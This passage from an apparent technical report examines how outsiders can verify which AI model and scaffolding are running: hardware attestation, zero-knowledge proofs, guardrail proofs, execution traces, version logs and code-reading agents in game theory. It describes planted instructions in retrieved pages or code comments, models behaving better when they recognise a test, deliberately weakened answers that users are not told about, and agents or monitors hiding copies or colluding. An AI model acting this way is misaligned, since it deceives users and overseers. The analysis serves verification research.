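A company could reuse a forged test record for every later deployment, so it would do more damage than a single forged attestation report. Since TEE.fail made forgery cheap for anyone with physical access, Imamura recommends running the test on a neutral third party's machine. If the chip maker stops trusting a version of its hardware or firmware, records signed under that version fail verification, and somebody has to repeat the tests on a repaired machine.

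A zero-knowledge proof avoids this dependence on hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes a proof that a company has secret weights which reach a stated score on a benchmark. Users then check during inference that the hash of the weights is the same. The proof hides the weights but reveals the general type of architecture. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work combining AI with cryptography and blockchains, describes a more flexible scheme called ZkAudit. The company first commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask it to compute any function of the data and weights and prove the result.

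Proving a benchmark score costs less than proving every answer, because the company has to do it only once per model version. Solberg calculated a cost of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so 500 such requests would cost $32. Solberg's system doesn't hide the weights, so this is only a rough guide to the cost for a secret model.

The drawback is that the company has to run the test questions itself, so it sees them. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show that a company that sees the questions too early can construct training data that makes an honestly trained model pass the audit and fail elsewhere. One such model had a valid proof of over 99% accuracy on the audit data, but scored under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The proof would have remained valid for every later answer from the same weights. Six of the nine published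 certification schemes that Luck and colleagues examined were at least partly vulnerable.

Their remedy is test data that is independent of the model and its training data. In practice, the company has to commit to the weights before it sees the questions, and the inspector needs new questions for the next audit. A TEE that releases only the total score lets the inspector reuse secret questions for longer. The *Attestable Audits* prototype could not benefit from this, because anyone can download its three benchmarks and train on them.

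### A language model as the reviewer

The company may also want to keep the software around the model secret. An attestation report then gives outsiders the hash of a program they can't read. Allen and colleagues describe a proposal to have a language model read the code inside a TEE, check it for known vulnerabilities, unsafe dependencies and back doors, and give it a score. The TEE signs this verdict together with the code's hash, and the code never leaves the TEE. When a running system later reports the same hash, users know the verdict applies to it.

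Allen and colleagues prefer this to a zero-knowledge proof for two reasons. The stronger one is that "contains no back door" is very hard to express as a set of equations, whereas a language model can look for a back door without a formal definition. The other is that a proof about a file doesn't show that the file is running, but matching the hash in the proof with the one in the attestation report would provide the same link.

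But the verdict is only the reviewing model's opinion, and the code's author may have written it to deceive that model. For example, a comment in the code could instruct the model to approve it. Allen and colleagues list reliability against such code as an open research question. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the idea, offers only a "soft guarantee".

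Choosing a reviewer also means trading capability against secrecy. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that runs in a TEE, inspects private files with tools, and records its answers in a chain of hashes so that nobody can alter them afterwards. A small model can run entirely inside the TEE. A stronger commercial model would find more, but its provider would see some of the secret material. The system also limits how many questions a verifier may ask, so that a hostile verifier can extract at most about 80 bits per session, or roughly ten characters of text.

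| Method | Does the provider see the tests? | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| *Attestable Audits* | No | The TEE and the inspector's choice of tests |
| *Laminator* | Yes, it supplies them | The TEE and whoever vouches for the test set |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | Yes | The proof software and the independence of the test data |
| Language model reviewing code | It may know the instructions | The TEE and the reviewing model's judgement |
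| Signed statement by a human inspector | Not necessarily | The inspector's honesty and skill |

### What the certificate carries over

Each automated method ties the result of one test to one hash. The signature can make that result look more exact than it is. The three 4-bit set-ups in the prototype ran the same model, but their MMLU scores ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to random sampling. A user who required at least 50% would have accepted two of them and rejected the third.

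A company can also exploit this randomness. Imamura warns that a developer may run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly, and the company has it tested 20 times on 500 fresh questions each. The standard deviation of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 2.2\%,$$

and the best of 20 scores will on average be about 4 percentage points too high. Every signature on the published record would be genuine. Imamura's advice is that users should specify in advance which tests they require. It would also help if the log recorded every audit when it started, so that a missing result would be noticeable.

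The test may also miss what the user cares about. If a model passes all 500 prompts, its failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 0.6%, and the result is weak evidence about other kinds of prompt. Only 1.78% of ToxicChat messages are jailbreak attempts, or about nine in 500. A model that recognised the test and behaved better during it would also get a valid certificate.

The certificate also becomes invalid when the model is updated, because changing even one weight changes the hash, however little this affects the model's answers. This is a minor problem for an automated benchmark, since the MMLU run on the H100 took only eight minutes, but a much bigger one for a person who has spent weeks studying the weights.

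### Binding what a person has learned

Someone who studies a model's internal structure may learn more than they could from any score. For example, they might find that its refusals depend on a few internal values that a little retraining would disturb. This would help them predict the model's behavior in untested situations. A TEE can sign a program's output, but the inspector develops this kind of understanding by following up surprises and changing the questions.

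The simplest solution is for the inspector to sign their report together with the hash of the weights. Duddu and colleagues use such certificates for properties that a program can't compute. But as Imamura points out, a certifier's signature doesn't prove that any inspection took place. An attested test at least proves that a known program ran on the files.

Inspectors could narrow this gap by working on the weights inside a TEE that records every experiment they run, much as *Agentic Witnessing* records its auditor's answers. Outsiders could then confirm that the inspector had spent three weeks on the model with hash 73, and see which experiments the report relied on. They would still have to trust the inspector's interpretation. Inspectors can also turn some findings into programs. If an inspector discovers that an internal value rises before the model gives a deceptive answer, a program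 can measure that value on a set of prompts, and a TEE can sign the result like any other score.

Such programs would also make updates easier to handle, because the inspector could run them again on the new weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system can sign a record of the update that includes the hashes of the old model, the new model and the extra training data. If the inspector can examine that data, the record helps them decide which parts of the study to repeat, but it can't show that the conclusions from the other parts still hold.

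## What can change the decision when the weights are right?

A model's weights only produce text. Other software, called scaffolding, controls what text the model receives and what happens as a result of its answer. Scaffolding includes instructions, filters, routers, memory and tools. A verifier who knows the inspected weights are running still has to find out what the scaffolding does and whether any of it will change.

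Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. An inspector has found that the model applies written policies reliably, and the hash of the running weights matches the inspected copy. A customer asks for €80 back for a kettle bought 40 days ago, and the shop's policy allows 30 days. The agent should refuse, but the customer could still get the money because of something that happens at any of seven stages:

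1. **Router.** A program chooses which model gets the request. It might send short questions to a cheaper model, which overlooks the date. The inspected model is running on its server but never sees the request.
2. **System prompt.** The shop's hidden instructions come before the customer's message. If an employee changes "30 days" to "60 days", the same weights approve the refund.
3. **Retrieval.** The software looks up the order and the policy and adds them to the prompt. An outdated policy page would make the refund look valid. So might a product review in which somebody has planted an instruction to approve all kettle refunds.
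4. **Sampling.** If the model is nearly undecided, a different random number can turn a refusal into an approval. The shop could also run the model again until it approves.
5. **Output filter.** Another program blocks or rewrites unsuitable answers. One meant to soften harsh replies could turn a refusal into an offer to pay.
6. **Tools.** The model can't move money. It writes a command, and the shop's software carries it out. A bug could pay €800 when the model wrote €80, or pay after a refusal.
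7. **Human approval.** An employee may overrule the model, or approve a payment after reading a summary that leaves out the purchase date.

No single party controls all seven stages. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, the provider runs the model, the serving software and the gateway that receives requests, while the developer (here, the shop) assembles the prompt and connects the tools. Outsiders write some of the documents in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues point out that current models have no mechanism to enforce the difference between the shop's instructions, the customer's message and a web page, because all three reach the model as tokens in one sequence. So even a provider that proves everything about its own servers can't prove that the refund followed the shop's policy.

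### How much the set-up matters

Scaffolding can greatly change a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple games without instructions in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard software and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%.

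The two set-ups differ mainly in memory. With the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

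| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 percentage points in the standard set-up and less than one in the adapted set-up, so an inspector can't measure each setting's effect separately and add up the results. Someone who tested the model only at low effort with the standard software would have greatly underestimated it. That would be a serious mistake in a test meant to show that a model can't do something dangerous.

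The developer can make the same mistake. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it was puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history. With them on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

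Games that take hundreds of moves depend heavily on memory, so the differences are probably smaller for tasks that need a single reply. The scores also measure ability, so they are weak evidence of whether scaffolding changes what a model refuses to do.

### Routing that the provider announces

A provider may also send requests to another model on purpose and say so. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer some requests to Fable 5. Anthropic did this to prevent misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. It expected the safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

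Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, decide which requests to divert. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* says that users see a message when the weaker model is answering, and that Fable 5 can also be set to refuse such requests. The destination has since changed for at least one topic. Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A customer who sent the same flagged biology question before and after the change would have received answers from two different models, neither of them Fable 5.

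Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which it released to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. If both products load identical files, a hash of the weights can't distinguish them, although Mythos 5 may help with a cybersecurity task that Fable 5 routes to a weaker model. A useful commitment for Fable 5 would therefore have to cover the classifiers, the routing rule and the fallback model as well as the main weights. The verifier could then check that an answer came from one of the permitted models and that the rule had selected the right one.

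At least one restriction was apparently less visible to users. Silicon Canals reports that when Fable 5 detected work on developing frontier language models, it gave less effective help instead of switching to Opus 4.8. It quotes the system card, Anthropic's technical description of the model: "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". *Behold Mythos!* instead lists requests about building cutting-edge AI among those that produce a message. The direct quotation is probably better evidence of the policy at launch, though Anthropic may have changed the policy since.

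Anthropic estimated that this restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A tester who drew requests at random would need about 10,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. A tester who knows which topic to ask about can find affected requests much more easily, so disclosing the rule helps outsiders even if individual users get no notice.

### Proving that a filter ran

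Several researchers have tried to extend signed evidence from the model to the software around it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, focus on guardrails, which are programs that check an agent's messages or actions. They consider a developer who advertises a well-known public guardrail but skips it or runs a weakened version.

Their system puts the guardrail inside a wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the agent. The wrapper starts in a TEE, whose hardware measures it. The developer then loads the private agent, which the hardware doesn't measure. For each request *x* and response *r*, the TEE signs

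$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(m,\; H(x, r)),$$

where *m* is the wrapper's measurement. The user compares *m* with the measurement of the published code and checks that the hash matches the conversation. The agent's instructions stay secret.

Jin, Duan and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on Amazon's servers. They changed a line of the guardrail's code ten times, and altered the signed report and the response a hundred times each. The check caught every change. Running in the TEE made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower, and each report took another tenth of a second to produce. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because the guardrail's whole software environment had to fit in protected memory.

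A valid report shows that the guardrail ran, but the guardrail may not work well. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails tested, classifies messages as safe or unsafe. In the experiment, it caught only 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were harmless. The guardrail also has to be public, so a dishonest developer can practise against it until a harmful answer gets through. Jin, Duan and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety. They also warn that an agent that can run commands inside the TEE might bypass the guardrail, and suggest letting developers load only text instructions.

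The experiment also had the substitution problem, because Llama Guard ran outside the TEE. The wrapper called it through OpenRouter, the marketplace where Bruckner found that hosts offering the same model sometimes gave noticeably different answers. The report therefore proves that the wrapper asked Llama Guard for a verdict, but not that Llama Guard's weights produced the verdict.

### Recording every step of an agent's work

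The framework by Grigor and colleagues covers more stages. It starts with an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's model, its tools, and how to verify each. The document also includes hashes of the code that builds each request and interprets each reply. A hash of the whole document becomes the agent's ID, so changing the listed model or the code that builds the prompt produces a new ID.

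While the agent works, the host records an execution trace:

$$\tau = \big((y^{(0)}, T^{(0)}),\; (y^{(1)}, T^{(1)}),\; \dots,\; (y^{(n)}, T^{(n)})\big).$$

Here *y* is the text the model writes at each step, and *T* lists the tools it calls, with the input and result of each call. In the refund case, the first step might contain the text "I'll check the order", a call to the order database with the order number, and the result "bought 40 days ago". The second step would contain the refusal and no tool calls. The verifier checks a proof for each step and confirms that the steps match. If the host changed "40 days" to "4 days" before passing the result back to the model, the steps would no longer match.

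Each component of an agent can use a different kind of proof. Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that combined notarised connections, which suit calls containing secrets, with a TEE proxy. The proxy is a protected program that relays messages between the agent and an outside service and signs a record of them. It adds almost no delay but sees the messages unencrypted, so Grigor and colleagues recommend it for public data such as prices. They prove that the whole trace is sound if every component's proof is sound, but only against attackers that all the components can withstand. A host that can forge the proxy's reports can therefore forge that part of the trace, however secure the notarised part is.

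Because the framework trusts outside services, a trace will still pass if the order database is wrong or the model's provider has switched models.

### Signing the link between request and answer

Requests often pass through gateways and resellers that add instructions, remove private details or repackage the answer. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to make these changes visible without altering existing services much. It adds a signed field to the response, containing hashes of the request as the customer sent it and the answer as delivered.

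If a trusted gateway rewrites the request, it signs a receipt containing the hashes of the request before and after the change. The receipts must form an unbroken chain from the customer's request to the one that was executed. Similar receipts cover changes to the answer. A customer who doesn't want every field fixed can name the ones to protect. The signature then also records which of those fields were absent, so a middleman can't fill in one that the customer left out without being detected.

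Chatbots usually send their answers in pieces, so Guan links the pieces into a chain:

$$c_0 = H(r, e), \qquad c_i = H(c_{i-1}, h_i).$$

*r* is the hash of the original request, *e* is the hash of the rewritten one, and *h<sub>i</sub>* is the hash of piece *i*. With the toy hash used earlier (the last two digits of 3 times the first number plus 7 times the second), if *r* is 20 and *e* is 61, then *c*<sub>0</sub> is 87. If the two pieces of the answer hash to 14 and 46, the chain goes from 87 to 59 and then to 99, and the issuer signs 99. Swapping the pieces gives 47, and leaving out the second gives 59, so the customer would notice either change.

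Checking took about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds in Guan's tests, so the delay looks small. But the tests ran on one computer with a simulated model, so they don't show how well the system would work across real companies. Guan states that the signature doesn't prove which weights ran or rule out hidden prompts and retrieval, and that a dishonest issuer can sign false statements. The customer still gets a signed record of what the issuer claimed, which could be useful in a dispute.

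The three proposals would catch different problems in the refund case:

| What goes wrong | Proof-of-Guardrail | Execution trace | AEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop skips its filter | Caught | Caught if the identity document lists the filter | Missed |
| A reseller rewrites the model's answer | Missed if the agent calls the reseller | Caught if the document names the original provider | Caught if the shop accepts only the provider's signature |
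| The shop pays €800 when the model wrote €80 | Prevented if payments go through the wrapper | Prevented if the payment service demands a proof | Missed |
| A retrieved page contains planted instructions | Caught only if the guardrail recognises them | Recorded, but the trace still passes | Missed |
| The provider routes the request to another model | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Covering the last row requires a method that ties an answer to particular weights, such as a zero-knowledge proof or a second run on a reference copy. Human approval is harder to cover. Software can sign a record of what the employee's screen displayed and which button they pressed, but it can't record whether they read the screen.

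### What can change after the check

Even a complete record of today's refund decision doesn't show how the agent will handle tomorrow's. Some later changes leave the hash of the inspected weights file exactly as it was:

| Change | Does the inspected file's hash still match? | What would reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| Update or fine-tuning (further training) | No | The hash of the new file |
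| New adapter | Yes | A separate hash of the adapter |
| New entry in the agent's memory | Yes | A hash of the memory, recorded with each answer |
| Return to an older version | Yes, if that version was inspected | An expiry date or a list of withdrawn versions |
| Fault in the chip's memory | Yes, on the disk | A second run of sampled answers |

Fine-tuning and adapters can also alter a model without the provider intending it. Many providers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, and Zhou and colleagues cite research in which customers used such services to remove a model's safety training. If the provider stores the result as an adapter, the base weights that the inspector examined don't change. The commitment therefore needs to name any adapter or state that there isn't one.

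Stored memory is easier to change, because anyone who talks to the agent may be able to add to it. A customer could tell the agent on Monday that the shop always accepts late returns of kettles. If the agent saves this as a fact, it may approve another customer's late return on Friday. The weights and system prompt haven't changed, but if the verifier re-ran Friday's request with an empty memory, the agent would refuse it. The verifier needs the memory as it stood on Friday to reproduce the decision.

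Outsiders may be unable to read some of this memory. In the adapted set-up for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the software carries between requests. A provider could publish a hash of this reasoning with every answer, which would stop anyone from altering it later without being detected. An auditor would still need to read the reasoning to find out whether it had influenced the decision.

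Returning to an old version is harder to detect than installing an unknown one, because the evidence for the old version is genuine. Suppose the inspector certified the toy model with the hash 73 in March and discovered in May that it could be tricked into approving any refund. The provider installed a corrected version in May but went back to the old one in June, perhaps because it was cheaper to run. The old hash was still in the log, and the inspector's signature on it was still valid.

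Finally, the weights can change in the chip's memory after loading. One flipped bit can matter a great deal or hardly at all. BF16 represents 0.5 with an exponent field of 126, and the number's size is 2 to the power of that field minus 127. Flipping the field's highest bit changes 126 to 254, so the weight becomes

$$2^{254-127} = 2^{127} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{38}.$$

Flipping the last bit of the same number changes it only from 0.5 to about 0.504. Server memory usually corrects single flipped bits, so accidental changes like this should be rare. An attacker who can write to the memory could make a subtler change that checks on the disk would not detect.

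### Version logs, repeated attestation and expiry dates

A *version log* records which version the provider declared and when. For the refund agent, each entry would need the date and hashes of the weights, adapters, prompt, routing rule and filter. If a body outside the company holds the log and the provider can only add entries, a customer can later establish which version should have handled a request, but the log doesn't prove that this version did handle it. The verifier could detect an undeclared version only with evidence from the running system that didn't match the current entry.

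*Repeated attestation* provides some of that evidence. A report describes the software at launch, so it is most useful if the machine restarts before each report. A restart reloads the weights from the checked disk and clears any changes to the chip's memory, so with daily restarts such a change can last at most a day. The agent's saved memory normally survives a restart. A provider could also run a different version between two checks if users don't require a current report with each session.

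*Expiry dates* limit the harm from old evidence. If the inspector's March certificate lasts a year, the provider can go back to the flawed version and present a valid certificate until the following March. If it lasts 30 days, the inspector can decline to renew it in May, and it will expire within 30 days. The inspector doesn't have to repeat weeks of study to renew a certificate, only confirm that no serious problem has been found. For this to work, users have to reject expired certificates, and a service that can't renew one in time may have to stop.

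Guan's signatures can also include an issue time, an expiry time, and a random number from the customer. The random number ties the answer to the current request, but the answer could still come from an older model.

### The power to change a model

Logs and certificates can show that a provider hasn't changed a model, but the provider may still be able to change it. This distinction mattered in a dispute between Anthropic and the United States Department of Defense (the Pentagon). Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

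On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, published by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in November 2026. Proof that the Pentagon was running the right weights on a particular day would not have answered that argument, which was about what the company could do later.

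The case doesn't settle how courts will treat AI suppliers. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

A customer could remove this power by keeping its own copy of the weights, running it on machines the supplier can't reach, and approving every update itself. The supplier would have to agree to hand over the weights, and could no longer fix a dangerous fault or strengthen a safeguard without the customer's approval. The customer would also have to judge whether each update was safe to install, which could mean inspecting the new weights.

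## How could two AI systems prove to each other what they run?

Computer programs already trade shares and bid for advertising space against one another. When AI agents negotiate, each has to judge whether the other will do what it promises, and reading the other's code would help. Game theorists have worked out what agents could achieve by reading each other's code. Their results assume that the code an agent reads is the code the other runs, and nobody can yet guarantee this in practice.

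### Programs that read each other

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version from Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, two strangers each choose between taking $1 for themselves and having $3 go to the other.

| | The other player gives | The other player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You give | $3 each | You get $0, the other gets $4 |
| You keep | You get $4, the other gets $0 | $1 each |

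You earn $1 more by keeping, whatever the other player does. Two selfish players who meet only once will therefore both keep ("defect") and leave with $1 each, although they would have had $3 each if both had given ("cooperated").

Suppose each player submits a program, and the programs can read each other before they choose. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get $3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most $1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Others had found the same program earlier, starting with McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

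The same trick supports many other outcomes, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if everyone else punished it. For example, one player could cooperate every time and the other only 60% of the time. The first would average $1.80 and the second $3.40. The first player would still accept this, because switching to any other program would trigger defection and earn it at most $1.

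Exact matching is fragile, because an extra space in one copy is enough to make both programs defect (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). Later work therefore looks at what the other program does instead of its text. One program searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's. Let *P* be the statement that both copies cooperate. If a proof of *P* existed, both copies would find it and cooperate, so *P* would be true. The proof system they use can prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*. Both copies therefore find a proof of *P* and cooperate.

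Another program simulates its opponent and copies the resulting move. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each cooperates without running a simulation in, say, 5% of cases. The chain of simulations then ends after 20 levels on average.

These programs tolerate harmless differences in the code, but Oesterheld asks which programs anyone could prove things about in practice. Proving things about a language model with billions of weights would be hard.

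### When the code on show isn't the code that plays

In Tennenholtz's model, both players hand their programs to one computer, which runs exactly what it receives. The model supplies the true code by definition, so neither player has to prove what it runs.

Real agents would normally run on separate machines. Suppose two agents agree to cooperate if they both run the toy model with the root hash 73. One agent sends 73 but runs a program that always defects. The honest agent sees a match, cooperates and gets nothing, while the dishonest agent gets $4. The honest agent would have been better off ignoring the code and defecting.

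Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggested that very capable AI systems might avoid damaging conflicts by letting others inspect copies of them. A reader asked how anyone would tell a true copy from a fake. According to one reply on the forum, there was plenty of work on open-source game theory, but "none of these papers really discuss" how an agent could verify that the code it received was the code the other agent was running. One co-author said they had assumed advanced systems might solve this problem in ways people can't foresee, but conceded that such systems might also find unforeseen ways to deceive.

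Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove how much depends on the assumption. In their model, a program doesn't necessarily read its opponent's code. It receives some information about the opponent's program π, written τ(π), which could be anything from the full text to nothing at all. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program π it might submit and any action *x* it might prefer, it can find another program ρ such that

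$$\tau(\rho) = \tau(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad \rho \text{ plays } x.$$

In other words, the player can always swap in a program that looks the same to the opponent but does something else. If both players can do this, stable pairs of programs can produce only the stable outcomes of the ordinary game. (The theorem covers programs that don't choose at random.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means both players defect. Reading code therefore helps only as far as it limits what the other side can secretly do.

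Duclaux and colleagues give black-box testing as an example. If one agent has only seen how a second behaves on a set of test questions, the second can behave in any way on all other inputs. Testing restrains the second agent only if it can't tell a test from the real negotiation.

In their simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation, which they present partly as a warning. Some safety methods use one AI system to monitor or argue against another, and two systems that can verify each other may collude more easily against the people relying on them. Designers of these methods may want to limit what the systems can learn about each other.

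### Inspecting, logging and simulating

People on the forums where these ideas developed have proposed several ways for an agent to check what another is running. The most direct is to examine the other agent's hardware. An inspector could attach a debugger, copy the machine's memory, work out which program is running and try to prove things about it. This gives good evidence about one machine at one moment. But it also lets the inspector copy the agent's weights, which may be worth more than the deal between them. The machine might also hold only a copy made for the inspection, while the original runs elsewhere with more computing power.

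Auditable logs would reveal less. Each agent would record its computations, and the other could check at any time whether the records match both the stated code and the behaviour it had observed. The checks that Karvonen and colleagues developed for language models work roughly like this, and they too depend on the log being kept honestly.

The agents could also exchange code and saved memory. Each would run the other's stated program in a sandbox and compare the program's output with what the other agent actually does. Over many exchanges, this would catch an agent whose real program usually behaves differently from the stated one. But a deceptive agent can run the stated program too, follow it in every minor exchange and depart from it once, when the stakes are high. One suggestion is to time the replies, since pretending takes some extra computation. But the checker would need to know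 the other machine's speed very precisely, and ordinary servers vary in speed with the number of other users.

Hardware attestation is the only one of these approaches that agents can already use routinely. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a system that treats every agent, base model, adapter and tool as untrusted until the hardware has measured it. Each agent's messages then carry a commitment to its full software configuration, which other agents can check before they let that agent join a shared task. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, which lets two protected machines check each other even when one has an Intel processor and the other has an AMD processor.

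All of this is subject to the weaknesses of the chips. As Allen and colleagues note, a report on secret code also gives other agents no reason to trust that code. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) argues that a company relying on an agent's output must verify the model, the adapter, the tools and any other agents that took part. If an agent passes half of its work to a partner, checking only the first agent does little to verify the result.

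### What else is the other side running?

Even a perfect proof that an agent runs a certain program doesn't rule out a second program on another machine. The agent might run the agreed negotiator in one building while an undisclosed copy of the agent in another prepares to break the deal.

To exclude this, the verifier would have to know the other side's total computing power. One forum proposal relies on knowing this. Suppose the other side owns 1,000 chips and the agreed program needs 600. The verifier could send a constant stream of puzzles that keep the remaining 400 busy, such as finding inputs whose hashes begin with a long run of zeros. These puzzles take a lot of work to solve but almost none to check. If the answers arrive on time, no chips should be free for anything else.

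The scheme fails if either number is wrong. If the other side has 50 chips that the verifier doesn't know about, it can run anything on those 50. If it finds a faster way to run the agreed program and needs only 500 chips, it can use the other 100 for something else. It could also buy specialised hashing hardware, which solves such puzzles far more efficiently than AI chips. An honest agent has to pay to keep 400 chips doing useless work. The verifier can't learn the total from the puzzles, so it has to rely on evidence such as chip sales, electricity use and site visits. A treaty inspector looking for the hidden 1% of a data centre would need the same evidence.

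For a narrow deal, the agents may not need to know about every machine. If a payment service accepts only instructions signed with a key that never leaves the attested machine, an undisclosed copy can't make the payment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a key would determine which program makes the move. A hidden copy could still act outside the deal, for example by attacking the other party after the payment. A broader promise therefore requires the verifier to know more about what else the other side runs.

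### Building a new agent together

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written a lot about decision theory, proposed that the agents build a new machine together instead of inspecting each other. They would exchange proposals until they agreed on a joint way of making decisions, then build an agent that follows it while each side watched the whole process. Both would then hand over their resources to the new agent and shut down. Dai called this "secure joint construction" and suggested that it would let agents achieve the same things as knowing each other's source code.

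When another forum member asked for a precise model, Dai offered a small game:

1. Each player sends a piece of text to a construction service.
2. The service builds one machine for each distinct text it receives and uses the text as that machine's program.
3. Each player decides whether to transfer its resources to the machine. If it does, the machine makes all of that player's moves.
4. The machines, and any players who kept their resources, play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

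In the equilibrium Dai describes, both players send the same program and transfer their resources. The program cooperates if both have transferred and defects otherwise. With the payoffs above, each player gets $3. A player that sends a different program or keeps its resources faces a machine that defects, so it gets at most $1. But both players refusing to transfer is also stable, because neither gains by transferring alone, so they still have to coordinate on the good outcome.

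The game shows that joint construction could replace reading code. But it assumes that the construction service is trustworthy, just as Tennenholtz assumes that his computer is, so it doesn't show that anyone could carry out joint construction.

Critics on the forums objected that joint construction only moves the trust problem, because each agent has to trust the new machine and believe that the other won't secretly build a rival or stay switched on after the handover. Defenders replied that an agent would gain little by building a defective machine, because the other is watching and wouldn't trust the result. They also expected an agent that stayed switched on to lose out to the new machine, which would have the combined resources.

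The defenders are right that a new machine is easier to check than an existing agent, whose history only its owner saw. Both sides can watch the chips going into the new machine, compile the software with their own tools and compare the hashes. Dai also proposed a way to remove the danger of transferring first. If only one agent transferred, the new machine could act exactly as that agent would have acted. It would carry out the joint plan only once both had transferred, so neither agent would lose anything by going first.

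This answer covers an agent that openly refuses to transfer its resources, but not one that hands over 90% of them and hides the rest. The new machine can't count resources it never received, so the agents again need outside evidence of what each of them owns. Distance is also a problem, because agents with business in two distant places might want a copy of the new machine in each, and each side would then have to check that the faraway copy hadn't changed.

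### Who proves first?

Dai noticed that being able to prove one's code could also reward aggression. Suppose two agents must divide $10, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Agent A rewrites its code to reject any offer below $9, then proves this to B. B can now choose only between $1 and nothing. If B takes the $1, A has gained by committing first, and every agent has a reason to commit to its own demand before it hears anyone else's.

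A forum user replied that this works only against an agent that takes A's commitment as given and makes the best of it, as standard causal decision theory recommends. If agents knew that B always refused unfair offers, they would gain nothing by committing to one. Dai answered that B would have to prove that it refuses such offers. Any agent would benefit from others believing this about it, so they have no reason to believe an agent that merely says so.

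The danger therefore depends partly on how the proof works. Dai described two trustworthy devices. With the *unilateral* device, A submits a text, and the device shows B whether it is A's code. A can use this to force its commitment on B. With the *consensual* device, both agents submit a text, and the device reports success only if the texts are identical and match A's code. B can defeat A's ultimatum by not submitting A's text.

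Another forum member found a flaw in the consensual device. One side could deliberately be absent when the success message arrived, so that its program treated the other as a defector while the other cooperated. Dai proposed that the two programs exchange random ones and zeros over an encrypted channel, and that each cooperate only after receiving a set number of ones before a deadline. The owners could cut the channel at any time but couldn't read it. To cheat, an owner would have to cut it after one program had received enough ones but before the other had, and the chance of guessing that moment shrinks as the required number grows.

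Present-day attestation can work with or without the verifier's participation. If the verifier has to send a fresh random number, it can decline to take part. But a company could instead use a public random value and publish the attestation report, which would make it hard for a rival to deny having seen the commitment.

### Bargaining inside a shared machine

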